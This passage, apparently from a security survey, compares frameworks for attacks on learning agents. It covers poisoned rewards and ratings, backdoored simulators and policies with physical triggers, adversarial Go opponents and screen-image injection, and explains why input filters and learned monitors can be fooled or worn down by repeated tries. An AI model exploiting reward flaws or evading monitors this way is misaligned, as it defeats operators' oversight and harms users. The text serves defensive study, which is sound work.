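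The framework includes backdoors and pixel attacks on agents that read screens. It covers rewards only as reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a badly designed reward without an attacker. Chu excludes attacks on models other than language models.

Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, starts instead from the content that agents meet online. It defines a trap as adversarial content designed to manipulate, deceive or exploit agents that visit it. SecurityWeek lists the six classes as content injection, semantic manipulation, cognitive state, behavioural control, systemic, and human-in-the-loop traps. Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026) explains that traps are classified by the part of the agent they attack, such as perception for content injection and reasoning for semantic manipulation. The cognitive-state class is the closest to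 poisoning. It covers attacks on an agent's long-term memory, knowledge bases and learned policies, according to TechChannel News' *Google DeepMind details how malicious content can create "AI Agent Traps"*.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, is the catalogue with the latest coverage, up to July 2026. It identifies 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources and sorts them into eight classes by the mechanism that makes them work. The largest class, with 70 attacks, is tampering with tools and their descriptions. Prompt injection has 57 attacks and appears in more papers than any other class. For each attack, the catalogue separately records where the attacker plants it, what triggers it, what the attacker wants and how long it lasts. It also reviews the evidence that defences work, and rates 32 of the 278 tested pairings of an attack with a defence as strong.

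Counts like these depend on what counts as a single attack. Before Truong-Le and colleagues reconciled the records, two coders had identified 367 attacks between them, but only 164 appeared on both lists. The coders agreed much more on classification, choosing the same class for 79% of the attacks they had both found. The paper acknowledges that its totals measure what researchers write about, not how often attacks happen.

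### Where rewards, dynamics and opponents fit

| Framework | Sorts attacks by | Rewards | Environment dynamics | Other agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Part of the agent, attacker's knowledge and access | Yes | Yes | Treated as a separate field |
| McMahan and colleagues | Moment in the loop | Yes | Yes, as changes of state | Only if recast as changes of state |
| *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | What the attacker perturbs | Yes | Yes, under "state" | No class for opponents |
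| Nguyen and colleagues | Risk category | No category | No category | Trust between cooperating agents |
| Chu | Layer and delay | Reward hacking only | No layer | Messages and collusion |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Mechanism | No class | No class | Attacks that spread between agents |

The frameworks in the last three rows leave a gap for language-model agents that companies train with reinforcement learning. Users who praise insecure code can change what a coding agent writes, and none of the three has a category for that. The existing classes for backdoors and compromised components could cover some of these attacks, since a poisoned reward ends up in the model's weights. Daze, for example, has a trigger, so it would fit the backdoor class in *Agents of Chaos*. But a model that has learned from dishonest ratings to skip a security check fits neither class, because it has no trigger and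 nobody has tampered with a component.

"Other agents" also has a narrower meaning in these catalogues than in game-playing. All 18 multi-agent attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues list spread from one agent to another through the messages they exchange. KataGo's adversary and SCAB's training partner sent no messages and had no trust relationship with the victim agent.

The 2026 catalogues aren't wrong, but a security team could mistake them for complete lists. Chu explicitly excludes other kinds of model, and Truong-Le and colleagues leave out adversarial examples that don't lead an agent to act. A team that trains its own agents could start with the five parts from 2018, add opponents and third-party policies, and borrow the practice of recording separately where an attacker plants an attack and what triggers it. For Daze, the team would record the simulator's code as the location and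 a foam cross hanging from the ceiling as the trigger. Different people are usually responsible for checking each.

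## Why input filters miss these attacks and which defences reach them

In all of these attacks an input filter would receive something, but rarely anything it could recognise as hostile.

| Attack | Channel | When | Access the attacker needs | What an input filter would receive | Defence with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered observations | Observation | Test time | Control of the camera feed, plus the policy and true state for the strongest attack | Pixels or sensor readings | Noise removal, against pixel noise only |
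| Adversarial opponents | Another agent's behaviour | Test time | A game against the victim, and a copy to practise on | Legal moves | Retraining, against attacks already found |
| Images on a screen | Observation | Test time | A posted image and the model's weights | A normal-looking picture | A separate planner with limits on each branch of its plan |
| Poisoned rewards | Reward | Training | Write access to the rewards | Numbers | Clipping, against values outside the normal range |
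| User ratings and customers' reward functions | Reward | Training | An account | Ordinary requests, ratings and scores | Bait answers for customers' rewards, none tested for ratings |
| Malicious simulator | Transition and observation | Training, with a trigger later | Authorship of the simulator | Simulated images, later a real one with a foam cross in it | Code inspection, recommended but untested |
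| Third-party policies | The policy, or a training partner's behaviour | During or after training, with a trigger later | Authorship of a partner, component or policy file | Normal inputs plus a small mark or a sequence of moves | Comparison with a trusted copy, for edited files only |

### Four reasons filters fail

A filter blocks or passes an input based on its content. Most of these attacks get past it for more than one reason.

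The simplest reason input filters miss these attacks is that they arrive through channels that carry no text. Camera frames, optimised image patches, rewards, simulated states and network weights are all numbers, and a Go move is a pair of coordinates, so a text classifier such as PromptGuard has no text to classify. This alone would be a minor problem, because engineers can filter numbers too, for example with existing range checks for rewards and anomaly detectors for images.

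A better filter doesn't help much when the content is legitimate and only its effect is hostile. Tseng and colleagues considered Go especially favourable to defenders, partly because an opponent has so few options, at most 362 per turn counting a pass. A filter with a complete list of legal moves would still have no grounds for blocking any of them. Filters likewise have no grounds for blocking a SCAB partner's moves, a user's thumbs-up, or a false reward of 0.9 in a task where 0.9 is a normal score. Daze's noise and random actions look like the randomisation that ordinary simulators use. SHIFT's false picture of an empty crossing is exactly what the camera should show when the crossing is empty.

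There is a mathematical limit on what any filter can do here. Let P be the distribution of honest inputs and Q the distribution of the attacker's inputs. If a filter blocks a share D of the attacks and a share F of the honest inputs, then

D − F ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, no filter that blocks 1% of honest inputs can stop more than 11% of attacks.

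The way round this limit is to give the filter more information. A camera frame that looks normal may contradict a GPS reading, and a rating that looks sincere may come from an account whose other ratings do not. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives the example of SkillFence, a defence for voice assistants that uses the owner's browsing history and installed apps to correct the assistant's misunderstandings.

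Poisoned rewards, dishonest ratings, malicious simulators and backdoored policies can alter an agent's weights before anyone installs an input filter. When a programmer later asks a poisoned model for code, the filter has no reason to block the request, because the fault is in the model's answer. A filter could catch a backdoor's trigger, but the operator would have to know that a foam cross or a particular sequence of moves was a trigger. A filter on the training data would act early enough, but it would need grounds for blocking content that looks legitimate.

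Finally, a filter that is itself a learned model can be fooled. This matters most for altered observations and images on a screen, where the attacker can adjust thousands of pixels. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the frames from each attack, since a high error suggests a strange image. In tests on Freeway against the DP-DQN defence, the results were:

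| Attack | Rebuilding error | Steps at which the agent's action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, at most one brightness level | 3.45 | 3.5% |
| Pixel noise, at most 15 levels | 4.36 | 3.2% |
| SHIFT-O | 1.02 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 1.05 | 51.4% |

The autoencoder thus rated false scenes as more normal than frames with almost invisible noise, even though the false scenes misled the agent far more often. The comparison favours SHIFT, because the attack used the same autoencoder to make its frames look realistic. A defender with a different detector might do better, unless the attacker also had access to it.

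Filters for computer-use agents have similar trouble. Foerster and colleagues describe one that learns from a few example attacks and fails on new kinds of attack. Another, AgentSentinel, has a language model review the agent's actions, but an attacker can corrupt that model too. Aichberger and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images.

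Even a very accurate learned filter gives weak protection against someone who can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances are probably higher.

### What limits on actions can do

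Some defences against prompt injection don't try to recognise attacks at all, so none of these four problems applies to them directly. They restrict what the agent can do. Let L(s) be the set of actions that the operator permits in state s, and let h(s, a) be the harm that action a would do there. Then

harm at any step ≤ max h(s, a), over all a in L(s)

This formula doesn't include the observation, the reward or the policy. The limit therefore holds even if an attacker corrupts any of them, provided that the software enforcing it has access to the true state and final control over the agent's actions.

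Suppose the parcel robot has a backdoor that makes it drive at full speed when it sees a cross. A separate controller that halves its top speed would cut the energy of a collision to a quarter, even if nobody knew about the cross. The same controller would help if the cause were a false camera image, a poisoned reward or a downloaded policy. It could also stop the robot at the top of a staircase, as long as it used a sensor the attacker hadn't falsified. We can only infer its value against Daze, because Rathbun and colleagues did not test such a controller on their robots.

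Computer-use agents can have similar limits. Aichberger and colleagues advise users to run these agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, with no sensitive data on it, so that a hijacked agent has no private files to copy. They also suggest a verifier that reads only the user's request and the agent's proposed actions, though they tested neither idea. A malicious patch can't act directly on the verifier, which never receives the screenshot, but an attacker might still hide something misleading in the text of the action.

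Privilege separation has been tested more. It stops a malicious image from adding actions to the plan, but the remaining risk depends on how the plan is built. Foerster and colleagues point out that an attacker may need to deceive the vision model only once to misuse a routine step, such as closing a cookie notice, but could need several coordinated deceptions to misuse a plan for transferring money.

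Token use varies widely between designs. The main system used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent, and 6.57 times as many with a second model checking the vision model's answers. An adapted version of Fides, a Microsoft system that calls the planner again after every step while hiding what the tools returned, used 29.6 times as many. With up to five attempts, it solved about two-thirds of a set of 60 tasks, roughly the same as the main system.

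### Where limits on actions fail

Limits on an agent's actions can't prevent harm from actions it needs to be able to take. KataGo must be able to play any legal move, including one that loses a large group. A self-driving car must be able to drive over a crossing, and a coding assistant must be able to write code. An operator could ban the insecure setting that Hillel and colleagues planted in their model, but the next attacker could choose a different flaw. For these agents, action limits can only cap the damage at the worst harm that the actions needed for normal work can cause.

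Privilege separation also assumes that the planner is sound. Foerster and colleagues consider an attacker who can't alter the planning model, which is reasonable for attacks through the screen. If dishonest ratings or a backdoor had already changed that model's weights, the system would carry out a bad plan. Separate rules on each tool call could still block some of the plan's steps.

Good limits can also be hard to write. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access to the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Clearing the agent's memory and setting new limits would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned during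 the first task. If the agent keeps its memory, the software has to work out new limits while that memory still contains untrusted content.

The problem is worse for agents that act through clicks and keystrokes. Like COBRA, the browser-agent system ceLLMate applies its rules to the web requests that these actions produce. This is harder on a desktop, where many actions never produce a web request. The parcel robot is easier to limit than a browser or desktop agent because its job rarely changes and engineers can set its top speed once.

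### Who could get the access

Many of these attacks require more access than a real attacker is likely to have, but preparing an attack and carrying it out can have different requirements. For example, preparing a hostile opponent in Go takes substantial resources, but the attack itself requires only legal moves.

Ranked from the least demanding access to the most, the attacks are:

1. **User ratings and customers' reward functions.** An account is enough. Researchers have used harmful rewards on the commercial service Tinker, but the attack through ratings has worked only on small open models. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about it.
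2. **Adversarial opponents.** Anyone who can play the victim can use a known strategy, and people have beaten Go programs on public servers with it. Finding a new strategy usually takes a copy of the program and a lot of computing.
3. **Images on a screen.** The attacker can simply post a picture, but making it requires the weights of the agent's model or, for some easier goals, a similar one. Researchers have tested this in simulated environments and on websites they controlled.
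4. **Third-party policies.** The attacker has to get a developer to use their policy, component or training partner, and later has to produce the trigger. The evidence comes from games and simulations.
5. **A malicious simulator.** Developers have to adopt an entire simulator, and someone then has to place the trigger where the robot will see it. Rathbun and colleagues made this work on two physical robots in a laboratory.
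6. **Poisoned rewards.** Most of the attacks need someone who can rewrite rewards throughout training, probably an insider or an intruder. The experiments were all simulations.
7. **Altered observations.** SHIFT needs the most, and it has worked only in games and simulators. A printed pattern by the road needs far less, but it also gives the attacker far less control.

The order of the middle items is debatable, since publishing a convincing simulator might be easier than getting a closed model's weights. But the objection about access is clearly strongest for SHIFT and general reward poisoning. It is weak for attacks through ratings and opponents, where the attacker needs only the access that ordinary users already have. Attacks through suppliers fall in between because they need deep access to the victim's training, but the victim grants it by installing the attacker's software.

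Attackers also have easier options. Christodorescu and colleagues review 11 real attacks on agent products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin, and note that none needed sophisticated technical tools. The attackers stole data, ran commands or took over accounts, all without using a false reward, a malicious simulator or an edited policy. Ordinary prompt injection will probably remain the more common threat while it stays this easy. A company that trains on its users' ratings should still worry about the attacks at the top of the list, because they don't require breaking into anything.

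### Combining defences

No single defence covers every channel, so an owner would need several. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reviews defences including adversarial and competitive training, other forms of robust learning, attack detection, and distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's outputs. These mainly strengthen the policy or check what it receives. An owner would also need to inspect simulator code and verify downloaded files, which are ordinary software-security tasks.

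The strongest results for individual defences come from tests on one channel at a time. DMBP was tested on altered observations, Bait on customers' rewards, COBRA on deceptive screens, and retrained versions of KataGo against hostile opponents. These tests don't measure how well the defences would work together.

Some combinations of defences could make an agent less secure. For example, adding random noise during training prepares an agent for bad sensor data, but a malicious simulator can hide its triggers in that noise. To protect against both, a developer could add the noise with trusted code outside the simulator, which would make any unexplained noise from the simulator easier to notice.

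### Recovery, spread and testing

| Attack | What remains when the attacker stops | Who is exposed | Would normal testing reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered observations | The policy is unchanged | The agent whose sensors the attacker controls | No |
| Adversarial opponents | The weakness remains for others to use | Anyone running the same policy | Rarely |
| Images on a screen | The policy is unchanged, but files or settings may not be | Any agent on a matching model that sees the image | No |
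| Poisoned rewards | The learned behaviour | Everyone who uses the policy | Often, if the change affects common situations |
| User ratings | The learned answers or habits | All users of the model | Only if someone tests the affected subject |
| Malicious simulator | The backdoor | Users of every agent trained in it | Not without the trigger |
| Third-party policies | The backdoor | Everyone who installs the policy or component | Sometimes, if normal performance also falls |

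An attack that leaves the policy unchanged can still do permanent harm, such as causing a crash, but the owner can use the agent again once the attacker no longer controls its input. After a training-time attack, the owner has to find the cause as well as repair or replace the policy, because retraining in a compromised simulator would plant the backdoor again. Similarly, a company that removes a poisoned model but keeps the dishonest ratings could have the same problem at the next update. Keeping earlier versions of the model and a record of which ratings went into each one would make recovery much easier.

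How far an attack spreads also affects which defences are useful. Giving each user a separate virtual machine can contain a hijacked computer-use agent, but it does not stop poisoned ratings, because one user's feedback changes the model that everyone else receives.

Testing before release can't catch an attack that hasn't started, though deliberately attacking the agent may expose a weakness. The SHIFT paper warns that a short attack on a running agent could cause harm before the agent detects that its last few frames were false. Testing is more useful against training-time attacks, because the damage is already in the policy and the owner has time to look for it before release. That time can be short, however. Cursor's releases can be five hours apart, so any search for a poisoned habit has to fit between them or continue after users already have the model.
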